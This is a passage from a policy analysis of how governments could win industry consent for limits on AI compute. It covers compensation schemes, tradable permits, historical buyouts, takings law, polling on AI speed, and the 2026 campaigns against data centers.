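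Conner worries about political abuse. Because the list of trusted partners is secret, a president could give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other, or hold back a company while approving a rival in which his family had invested. Conner has no evidence that either has happened. He would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps an override by Congress. Conner and R Street agree that the June process was bad, but R Street's objection is more basic, so they do not necessarily agree on what should replace it.

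PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that parts of the industry had come to want formal regulation like Biden's. It also quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, who described the new arrangement as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Anthropic had called for a fair and transparent statutory process before the letter, and its response only repeated that call. The episode therefore cannot explain the company's position, though it gave Anthropic a vivid example to cite.

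The September negotiations in the Senate are better, though still weak, evidence of an effect. The proposed terms included a right to challenge a blocked release in federal court, which looks more valuable after a summer in which Anthropic lost its best products overnight and OpenAI had to wait for permission. But the negotiators may also have been responding to that summer's security incidents, so the influence of the June letter is hard to isolate.

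Large developers also have reasons to keep the informal system. They know the officials, have read the framework, and can negotiate a release in less than two weeks. An analysis in Just Security suggested looking at how voluntary rules empower both the White House and the industry. A start-up that doesn't know the officials has more to gain from published criteria but less influence over whether Congress writes any.

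A new law would not necessarily protect developers either. Unless Congress also limited the Commerce Department's existing powers, the department could still block a model by letter even if its developer had met every requirement of the new law. Developers are therefore likely to ask for deadlines, a right of appeal and a promise that the statutory process is the only way to block a model. These terms would make a law on releases easier for them to accept, but would do little to persuade Nvidia or the cloud companies to accept a limit on chips, because the June orders did those companies no comparable harm.

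## What compensation could win consent

Deadlines and a right of appeal would cost the government little and might win developers over to a licensing law. A company that expects a rule to destroy part of its business will want more, such as a side payment, which is something of value given to a likely loser in return for accepting a rule. The payment can be cash, an exemption, a guaranteed customer or a different law that the loser wants.

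### The price of an opponent's consent

Suppose an opponent would lose *L* if a rule took effect. By spending *c* on a fight, it can block the rule with probability *q*. If it fights, it spends *c* whatever happens and loses *L* only if it fails, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. If it accepts a payment *T* and lets the rule pass, it loses *L* − *T*. It does at least as well by accepting when

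*L* − *T* ≤ (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, which simplifies to *T* ≥ *qL* − *c*.

For example, suppose the rule would cost an opponent $100 billion (*L*) and fighting it would cost $0.5 billion (*c*). If the opponent had a 90 percent chance of blocking the rule, it would want at least $89.5 billion in compensation. With a 30 percent chance, it would accept $29.5 billion. That $60 billion difference comes entirely from the chance of winning and is far larger than the cost of the fight.

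The rule's sponsors can make a similar calculation. If the rule is worth *B* to the public, fighting yields (1 − *q*)*B* on average and paying yields *B* − *T*, so they should pay no more than *qB*. If *B* is $150 billion, both sides are better off with any payment between $89.5 billion and $135 billion for the strong opponent, or between $29.5 billion and $45 billion for the weak one. A deal is therefore possible in principle whenever the rule is worth more than the opponent would lose, however strong the opponent is. In practice, *B* is mostly a reduction in risk that nobody can measure well, while *T* appears in the federal budget.

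The two sides also have to agree roughly on *q*, the chance that the chipmaker could block the rule. If the chipmaker thinks that chance is 90 percent and the sponsors think it is 30 percent, it will ask for $89.5 billion and they will offer at most $45 billion. Nvidia helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, so it has some reason to rate its chances highly. A crisis could lower everyone's estimate, including Nvidia's.

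A government known to pay for consent also encourages opposition. In the example, each percentage point that a company adds to its chance of blocking the rule raises the payment it can demand by $1 billion, so spending an extra $100 million on lobbying could be very profitable. If several companies can each block the rule alone, sponsors have to pay all of them, and the last to agree can hold out for more.

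Frontier developers might need fairly little compensation. If they really are in an assurance game, where each would accept limits as long as its rivals did too, a limit that binds them all would do them little harm and may even benefit them. Most of the compensation would have to go to their suppliers and to anyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

### What governments could offer

The simplest compensation is grandfathering, which exempts existing models or chips from a new rule. Exempting models would protect the products that earn developers revenue today, and exempting chips would protect the companies that own them. Neither exemption would do much for Nvidia, which worries about future chip sales. Supporters of the rule would also have to accept whatever dangers existing models pose.

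Tradable permits extend the same idea. A regulator fixes the total amount of compute that developers may use for some purpose, issues permits for that amount, and lets companies buy and sell them. If companies receive the permits free, the permits themselves are the compensation. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, proposed such a system for running AI models, mainly to save energy and help smaller companies, and described the two usual ways of giving permits away. Under grandfathering, company *i* receives

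*A*ᵢ = *γH*ᵢ,

where *H*ᵢ is its past use and *γ* is a fraction below one. If *γ* is 0.8, a company that used 100 units gets permits for 80, and a new company gets none. Under benchmarking, the regulator multiplies a company's current output by a standard for how much compute each unit of output should need. This treats growing companies better, but the number of permits then grows with output, so the cap is less firm.

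Free permits can be worth a lot because a cap makes compute scarce and lets companies charge more for what they produce with it. In a study of proposed American carbon limits, Lawrence Goulder, Marc Hafstead and Michael Dworsky (2010) found that giving away fewer than 15 percent of the permits would generally be enough to protect the profits of the most vulnerable industries. The government could have auctioned the rest. Under a compute cap, cloud companies with more customers than chips could probably raise their prices too. But a developer's main loss would be the better model it could not build, and higher prices for its current model might not make up for that.

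In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) suggested weighting permits by risk, so that a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer of them for the same training run. Calero is skeptical of cap-and-trade for AI because a ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a computing operation used in frontier research is not interchangeable with one used in a start-up. In a market, permits also go to the highest bidder, which might be the company closest to automating its own research. Risk weights would address both problems, but they would require officials to judge each developer's risk, which a simple cap avoids.

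If research is limited, the most valuable promise to developers might be that someone will buy the compute this frees. The AI Futures Project's minimum share for outside customers would require developers to sell compute without requiring anyone to buy it. Suppose a developer with a million H100s has to offer 51 percent of its compute to outside customers, but they want only 38 percent. The government could rent the remaining 130,000 chips for public research or hospitals. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $3.4 billion a year. Chipmakers would benefit too, since a developer with a guaranteed buyer has less reason to cancel its chip orders.

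If the rule left chips idle, the government could buy them. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, a million H100s would cost roughly $31 billion, and older chips should cost less. Lenders and heavily indebted cloud companies would probably be the most eager to sell. But a buyback would pay chip owners but not chipmakers, and without a limit on new sales, the owners could spend the money on newer chips.

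Faster permits for power plants and transmission lines would appeal to utilities, builders and cloud companies. IFP combines its preparations for pacing with proposals for Congress to secure enough electricity for AI and make sure that companies can build data centers. It also recommends tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. IFP presents this package as a way to extend America's lead, but it could also be offered in exchange for accepting limits on AI. The offer would suit a limit on research, since companies would still need power for the chips that serve customers, but a power permit would have very little value under a freeze on chips.

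Sponsors could offer export controls on chips, which would please Anthropic and the many legislators who worry about China, but most of the loss would fall on Nvidia, another opponent. Access to the same chips could also be used to reward other countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes allowing exports only to countries with certified rules for frontier AI.

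Liability protection would cost the Treasury nothing. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball under which leading developers could choose to meet safety standards certified by private bodies overseen by the government, in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Developers of open-weight models might value this most, since they cannot control what users do. But people harmed by AI might get no compensation, and developers would have less reason to take precautions beyond the standard. Amodei opposes such protection, which makes it harder for Anthropic, though not its competitors, to demand it in return for consent.

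Federal preemption of state laws is the form of compensation Congress has come closest to using. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors, followed their June draft with the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. The Senate terms that Stan reported in September would require much more of developers in return. Sponsors who trade preemption for audits will not be able to offer it later for a compute cap.

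| Payment | Who would want it most | Who would bear the cost | Rule it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | Established developers, chip owners | New companies; the public, if old models are dangerous | Most rules short of a ban |
| Free tradable permits | Companies with high past use | New companies; the Treasury, which gives up auction revenue | Cap on compute |
| Guaranteed demand | Developers, cloud companies, chipmakers | Taxpayers | Limit on research share |
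| Chip buybacks | Lenders, indebted cloud companies | Taxpayers | Low cap, or a pause that idles chips |
| Liability protection | Developers, especially of open-weight models | People harmed by AI | Licensing |
| Federal preemption | Developers and their investors | States | Testing or licensing |
| Faster power permits | Utilities, builders, cloud companies | People living near new sites | Limit on research share |
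| Tighter export controls | American frontier developers, critics of China | Chipmakers and equipment makers | Any purely American limit |
| Shares of AI income | Voters | AI shareholders or permit buyers | Auctioned permits |

### Paying the public

A compute limit could also hurt voters by slowing growth or delaying medical advances, and a share of AI income might compensate them. People who agree on little else already support the idea. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Trump wants the public to become "essentially" a partner in AI companies. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Amodei has said that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. The newsletter essay *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem* points out that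 this agreement ends when people must choose between cash, stock and jobs.

Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The resulting fund could pay out 5 percent of its value each year, and Sanders expects the first payments to be about $1,000 a person. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron 2026), a critical newsletter essay, puts the portfolio at $7 trillion. Five percent of that is $350 billion, so the payments to individuals would use nearly all of it and leave little for the housing and health care that the fund is also meant to support. Because the bill would not let the fund sell its stock, the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

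A dividend from a fund of AI stock might make compute limits less popular. If a strict cap cut the fund's value by 10 percent, each person would lose about $100 a year. A dividend from auctioned permits would give voters a reason to keep the cap, because the permits are valuable only while the cap restricts somebody. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes permits for compute and robots among the ways to share the gains if AI can replace all human work. The paper expects most income would then go to the owners of physical capital such as compute. If so, the permits would become more valuable just as people needed the money.

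The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* uses this combination. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year by trading compute permits, and the proceeds pay for a citizens' dividend. By then only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. In today's economy, paying 340 million people $1,000 a year each would take $340 billion in annual permit sales, nearly half of what the four largest cloud and internet companies will spend on capital projects in 2026. A full pause would raise nothing because there would be no permits to sell. If the government auctions permits for the public's benefit, it cannot also use them to compensate companies.

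### What earlier bargains paid, and what they bought

In 1990 Congress voted to cap power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. The cap was eventually set at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level, and utilities got nearly all the permits free. At $150 a ton, a typical price in the 1990s, a year's permits were worth about $1.3 billion. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, which burned a lot of high-sulfur coal, shared 200,000 extra permits a year in the first phase. *The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004 while coal-fired generation rose by 25 percent.

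Congress did not compensate everyone the bill would hurt. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed generous benefits for coal miners who would lose their jobs, but the Senate rejected the plan by one vote and still passed the final bill 89–10. This fits the bargaining condition, since a group's compensation depends on its power to block the rule as well as on its losses.

The tobacco buyout of 2004 is a warning that Congress can pay compensation without passing the regulation proposed alongside it. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco farmers could grow, which kept prices high. Congress ended the quotas and paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3 a pound. The payments totaled about $10 billion over ten years and were funded by cigarette makers and other tobacco companies. Between 2002 and 2007 the number of tobacco farms fell from about 57,000 to 16,000, although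 the harvest shrank by only about a tenth. The Senate had voted to combine the buyout with federal regulation of tobacco products, but House negotiators dropped the regulation, which did not become law until 2009.

Germany compensated a wider range of groups. A commission of industry, unions, environmental groups and coal regions agreed in 2019, with one vote against, to end coal power by 2038. The law that followed gave €4.35 billion to the two main operators of lignite (brown coal) plants, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG. The government also offered coal regions up to €40 billion, about nine times what the two companies got. Owners of hard-coal plants bid for payments to close, and in the first auction the government retired 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million, well below the maximum price it had set. In 2022 RWE agreed to end its coal power by 2030 without further compensation.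 Critics had argued that rising carbon prices would make the plants unprofitable anyway, which suggests that Germany overpaid.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India at first stayed out, partly because they wanted help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with an initial three-year budget of $160 million that would rise to $240 million if both countries joined, which they did. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion on the extra costs that developing countries face in switching to other chemicals, and the world has eliminated roughly 98 percent of the substances covered. Monitoring was still necessary after payment. The fund gave China about $150 million to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), yet in the 2010s scientists sampling the air detected new emissions of one of them and traced much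 of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling could not detect a secret training run.

### Why compute would cost more

Germany's coal buyout and the US tobacco buyout mostly sped up declines that were already under way, but AI compute use is still growing fast. If a developer's use would have tripled in a year, permits for 80 percent of its past use would cover only 27 percent of what it wanted. The developer would compare its permits with its planned use, which past use predicts poorly.

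Expected profits are also much larger in AI. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of the revenue of DuPont, their largest producer, while AI chips bring in most of Nvidia's. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. A rule that cut this by a third would cost the shareholders of this one company about $280 billion, roughly 28 times the tobacco buyout. If a freeze on chips led to hundreds of billions of dollars a year in lost sales, Congress would not plausibly pay suppliers in full.

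Delaying a company's profits costs it much less than eliminating them. If investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a pause that delays all of them by one year reduces their present value from *V* to *V*/1.1, a loss of 9 percent. For a company worth $850 billion, that is about $77 billion, and the company would accept less if it probably could not block the rule. This estimate assumes that customers wait and that no rival gets ahead during the pause. Compensation might therefore be affordable for a temporary limit where it would not be for a permanent one, though companies would have to believe that the limit was temporary.

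The lack of a substitute may be the most important difference. Utilities could install scrubbers or buy low-sulfur coal, and refrigerator makers could switch to other coolants, so both industries could meet the goals of the rules and keep their customers. The nearest substitute for compute is a better algorithm. Paying developers to use less compute would encourage them to find one, so the public could pay for a slowdown without getting one. Companies also adjust quickly to stay under thresholds. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* reports that when the United States put a tariff on Japanese motorcycles above 700 cubic centimeters in 1983, manufacturers were selling 695-cubic-centimeter models within months.

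A limit on research would let chip owners switch their chips to serving customers, so compensating them would cost much less than under a freeze.

### What the Constitution requires

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". If the government made companies hand over their chips, it would almost certainly have to pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the clause protects personal property, such as raisins, from physical seizure just as it protects land. The usual measure of compensation is market value, so a compulsory buyback would cost about as much as a voluntary one.

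Courts would judge a limit on how companies use their chips differently, under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which weighs a rule's economic impact, its interference with reasonable expectations when people invested, and the character of the government's action. The government usually wins. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value when Kansas banned alcohol. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), it gave special protection to land that loses all its economic value, but said owners of personal property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

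Supporters of a pause can also cite *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which the Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Nvidia would have an even weaker claim over lost sales. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court denied compensation to a steelmaker's customer whose profitable contract became useless when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output during the First World War.

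Disclosure rules could also expose the government to compensation claims. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. A law requiring developers to publish research details should therefore not promise to keep those details secret.

Congress could thus impose most compute limits without paying anyone, so compensation would be mainly a political choice. But companies could still sue, and uncertainty about the outcome gives them some bargaining power. An American deal could pay companies to give up their legal claims, as Germany did in its contracts with the lignite companies.

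### Whether each side would keep its promises

A company that accepts a compute limit in return for ten years of payments has to trust five future Congresses to keep paying. If it expects the government to pay *T* with probability *r* and nothing otherwise, it needs *rT* ≥ *qL* − *c*, or *T* ≥ (*qL* − *c*)/*r*. With *r* at one half, the strong opponent in the first example would need a promise of $179 billion, far more than the $100 billion it stands to lose. At that price, it would usually be cheaper for the government to make the promise credible than to offer more money.

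Sulfur permits show why companies might worry. Under the 1990 law, a permit was not a property right, and the government could limit or end it. After new regulations and court rulings made most of the permits unnecessary, their price fell almost to zero, and utilities that had saved permits for later lost nearly everything they had put aside. Christoph describes a similar risk in Europe's carbon market, where governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. Regulators there later used the same power to change the rules to rescue the market. They tightened the cap, and covered emissions have fallen by about 47 percent.

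Courts sometimes enforce the government's promises. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting rules, which Congress then abolished. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. Congress also promised in the Affordable Care Act to cover part of health insurers' losses, then blocked the money through spending bills. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Court ruled that the government owed the insurers about $12 billion. By then they had waited years, and some had closed.

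A signed contract is therefore safer for recipients than a clause in a statute, and payment in advance is safer still. The tobacco buyout used contracts and a dedicated source of money, and recipients could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum. But a company paid in advance could accept the rule and begin lobbying for repeal the next day. Instalments that stop if the rule is repealed would give it a continuing reason to defend the rule, much as free permits do.

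Compensation is harder to settle for compute limits because they need tightening as algorithms improve. If the original deal covers only the first cap, each reduction starts a new negotiation over compensation. Congress avoided this problem with sulfur dioxide limits by writing two phases into the original law. A compute law could similarly include a schedule of falling caps, but algorithmic progress is much harder to forecast than the cost of a scrubber was.

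### When companies pay the government

Companies can also pay the government, as when Nvidia agreed to hand over part of its revenue from chip sales in China in return for relief from an existing limit. A company that would gain *G* from relief, and could instead spend *c* on lobbying to win it with probability *p*, should be willing to pay the government up to (1 − *p*)*G* + *c*. It should therefore be willing to pay more when lobbying is less likely to succeed.

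According to CSIS, critics of the sales hint that the money, or Trump's wish to meet Xi Jinping, persuaded the administration to lift its ban, while supporters reply that the chips were weak enough to sell anyway. Either way, the deal gave the Treasury a financial interest in more sales. A government that relied on revenue from auctioning compute permits might likewise want to sell more of them, although a tighter cap would raise their price.

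Public ownership raises the same concern on a larger scale. In July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), which linked the offer to rising political pressure. Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). If OpenAI is valued at $850 billion, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American. With the 5 percent payout in Sanders's bill, each person would receive around $6 a year.

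Giving the public a stake is a small price for AI companies if it protects them from a serious limit. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the conflict between owning a company and regulating it. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, a conservative critique of Sanders's plan, objects that the government would have an incentive to make sure the companies never fail.

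Sanders's bill would address part of this by banning bailouts and giving the fund voting shares, which would let its board stop a company from doing something harmful. A government with half the votes might not need a law to slow a developer down. But the president would nominate all seven board members, subject to Senate approval, and the current president opposes slowing AI development.

### Who would resent the payments

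Free permits and exemptions based on past use favor companies that are already large. A start-up would have to buy permits from its competitors, which might refuse to sell. Congress anticipated this problem in 1990 and held back a small share of sulfur permits for public auction each year. A compute regulator could reserve a much larger share for new companies, but that would leave fewer permits to offer the incumbents whose consent it needed.

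Cash would probably be the hardest form of compensation to defend in public. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Nobody asked them about compensating the companies for a safety rule, but it is hard to imagine many would like it. Stock ownership is also very unequal. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that its Gini coefficient in the United States, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is above 0.9, compared with 0.42 for income. Money paid to AI companies would therefore mostly benefit people who are already rich.

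Campaigners against AI bailouts could object to compensation on the same grounds. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* that Washington is already bailing out AI companies through tax breaks and direct investment. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* draws on the rescues of 2008, when some of the country's largest companies received money on very favorable terms. Compensation for obeying a new law is not a bailout, since the government would be causing the loss. But a politician defending the payments would have to explain that difference, which is harder than calling them a bailout.

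Payments in kind attract less anger, partly because few voters notice them. That makes them easier to pass, but it also helps companies get more than their consent is worth. Money for workers and local governments is visible and fairly popular. Germany spent most of its compensation money that way, and an American version could replace some of the tax revenue that counties like Loudoun would lose. It would not win Nvidia's consent, but it might persuade legislators who care more about their districts than about the company.

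## Voters and the campaign against data centers

Members of Congress also have to consider what voters want. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and in 2026 people in nearly every state organized against the data centers it runs on. But pollsters rarely ask about a compute cap, and many people who oppose data centers are worried about their electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

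### What pollsters asked

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organization, polled Americans about two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. If Republicans made up about a third of the sample, the Republican figure has a margin of error of around five points, so the true share could be slightly under half. The poll did not ask about a pause, a licence or a ban.

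In 2025, Gallup asked something closer to a policy question in a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help America compete in technology. Neither organization had an obvious interest in finding support for slower development.

Two campaign groups have paid for more direct survey questions: the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter that proposed a six-month pause, and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI hired the polling company YouGov to survey British adults.

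| Poll | Dates and sample | Question, in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (neutral) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Gallup (neutral) | April 25–May 5, 2025; 3,128 US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
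| Future of Life Institute (campaign) | September 29–October 5, 2025; 2,000 US adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI, and when? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| YouGov for ControlAI (campaign) | January 16–17, 2025; 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove AI is safe before release? Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | 87% yes to proof, 60% yes to a ban |

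The Future of Life Institute's 64 percent combines people who would support different laws. Someone who wants proof of safety first might be satisfied with a strict licence, while someone who answers "never" wants something like the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. YouGov asked about the two ideas separately in Britain, and support was 27 points lower for a ban than for proof of safety. American opinion may differ, but the gap suggests that it would be easier to win public support for licensing than for a ban.

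None of these polls mentioned FLOP or chips. A politician could reasonably cite them as evidence that voters would tolerate a compute cap, but not that voters have asked for one.

### Costs, jobs and China

In 2023, Jamie Elsey and David Moss of the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 Americans on a pause in AI research and found 51 percent in favor and 25 percent against. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support with several other wordings. Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral phrasing might explain the difference, which would make the effect of wording seven to ten points. This comparison is rougher than an experiment that gives random halves of one sample different versions of the question. More people still favored a pause than opposed it under the more neutral phrasing, but a difference of seven to ten points would matter in a close vote.

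Gallup's question did mention a drawback, slower development, and 80 percent accepted it. But slower development is abstract. People might answer differently if a pollster told them that a pause could shrink their retirement savings or delay a cancer drug, as opponents of a real bill would.

Supporters and opponents of limits on AI could both campaign on jobs. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that protecting American workers should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, and most said the same of economic growth, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an AP report. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Supporters of limits would talk about drivers like him, while opponents would point to the electricians building data centers.

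In AP-NORC's poll, slightly under half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority, compared with about 8 in 10 for keeping AI under human control. But people rated each goal separately, so nobody had to choose between them, and many people want both. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent would accept slower development, so at least 59 percent must have given both answers.

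Poll answers depend heavily on how the question mentions China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked voters to choose between racing to build extremely powerful AI first and a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, which the wording presented as protecting national security. If voters were asked whether America should stop while China continues, national security would become a reason not to stop, and Trump would frame the Sanders–Casar bill that way.

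Voters also have other concerns. When Gallup asked people each month in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, almost nobody named AI. Attention has grown since, but voters in the 2026 midterms were also thinking about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A legislator who voted against an AI limit in 2025 probably risked very little, even though most constituents would have disagreed with the vote.

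### Moratoria and ballot measures

Data centers have given people a more concrete reason to vote on AI. According to *Q1 2026*, a report by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, state legislators filed more than 300 data-center bills in the first six weeks of 2026. Proposals for statewide moratoria appeared in 14 states and came from members of both parties.

Maine at first came closest to enacting a moratorium on data centers. Its legislature approved one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and campaigners in other states turned to ballot measures instead, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation.

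New York went further in June, when its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data-center permits. The freeze would be the country's first statewide moratorium if the governor signed it (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a moratorium of up to a year by executive order. It covers proposed sites that could draw at least 50 megawatts, unless the state had already accepted their permit applications as complete (Randolph, 2026, *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the affected projects at $10 billion. Some legislators think the order is too weak, and in early December a bill with stricter rules was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center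 Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*).

Seven months before signing the order, Hochul had insisted that a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models be removed from New York's AI safety law. She was willing to stop American companies from building data centers but not from releasing models. One likely reason is that states have long experience refusing permits for buildings that use a lot of power and almost none judging AI models.

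Most restrictions are still local. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that by September, towns and counties were passing them before any developer had proposed a project. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and all but one went against data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut and Defiance banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned all data centers. In one Wisconsin community, voters will now have to approve any development costing more than $450 million.

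Opponents won 40 out of 41 contests, but mostly in places where they had already organized, so the results exaggerate hostility in the country as a whole. A statewide poll by Bowling Green State University in October is better evidence. It found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. A year earlier, Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, asked Americans about a data center near their home, and 44 percent were in favor and 42 percent against. The polls covered different questions and places, but opposition has probably grown.

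Several winners in November's governors' races also support a halt. Ruddock lists Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine, and notes that Gina Hinojosa of Texas had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so these victories do not show that the candidates won because of their positions on data centers.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

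Data Center Watch, Relae and Heatmap have each counted projects that met local opposition, with quite different results. The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance as $68 billion in US* (2026), Relae's from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), and Heatmap's from its own *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | Projects | Planned investment | What counts |
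|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January–March | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | July–September | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped after community pushback |
| Heatmap | July–September | Not given | About $130 billion | Canceled after sustained opposition |
| Heatmap | Year to early October | Not given | At least $260 billion | Canceled after sustained opposition |

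Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, although both counted projects that had ended. Heatmap may have found more of them. It surveys officials, regulatory filings and local news, and considers its figure an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost.

Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, so it is not comparable to the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend this year. The total may also overstate the opponents' effect, because some of the projects might have failed anyway for lack of power or customers, and a company may propose several sites when it needs only one. The trend is more reliable than the total. Relae counted seven stopped projects in the third quarter of 2025 and 16 a year later. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 by refusing approval or changing zoning, and developers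 withdrew the other five.

### The federal moratorium bills

In July, Siegel and Portuondo (2026) found little interest in Congress in a national halt to data center construction (*Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). By the end of the month, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was threatening one if his party won the House. He argued that construction should stop unless data centers had guardrails (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*).

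Two weeks after the election, a group of leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to News From The States' *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup of new* (2026). One of them was Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms for bringing most important bills to the House floor. The group supports the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, the House counterpart of Bernie Sanders's bill. The act would halt new construction until Congress passes rules for AI, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026).

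Committee chairs are a major obstacle for the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, but the data center moratorium may have the support of one chair, and another is at least willing to use it as a threat. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, remains firmly opposed (Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*), but he is chair only until January. A House vote in 2027 is therefore plausible. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants more data centers.

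Pallone's threat could matter even if the moratorium never passes. Like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, a halt to construction would make companies want AI rules quickly. But they would lobby for weak ones, because any rules that satisfied Congress would end the halt.

### Who opposes data centers, and why

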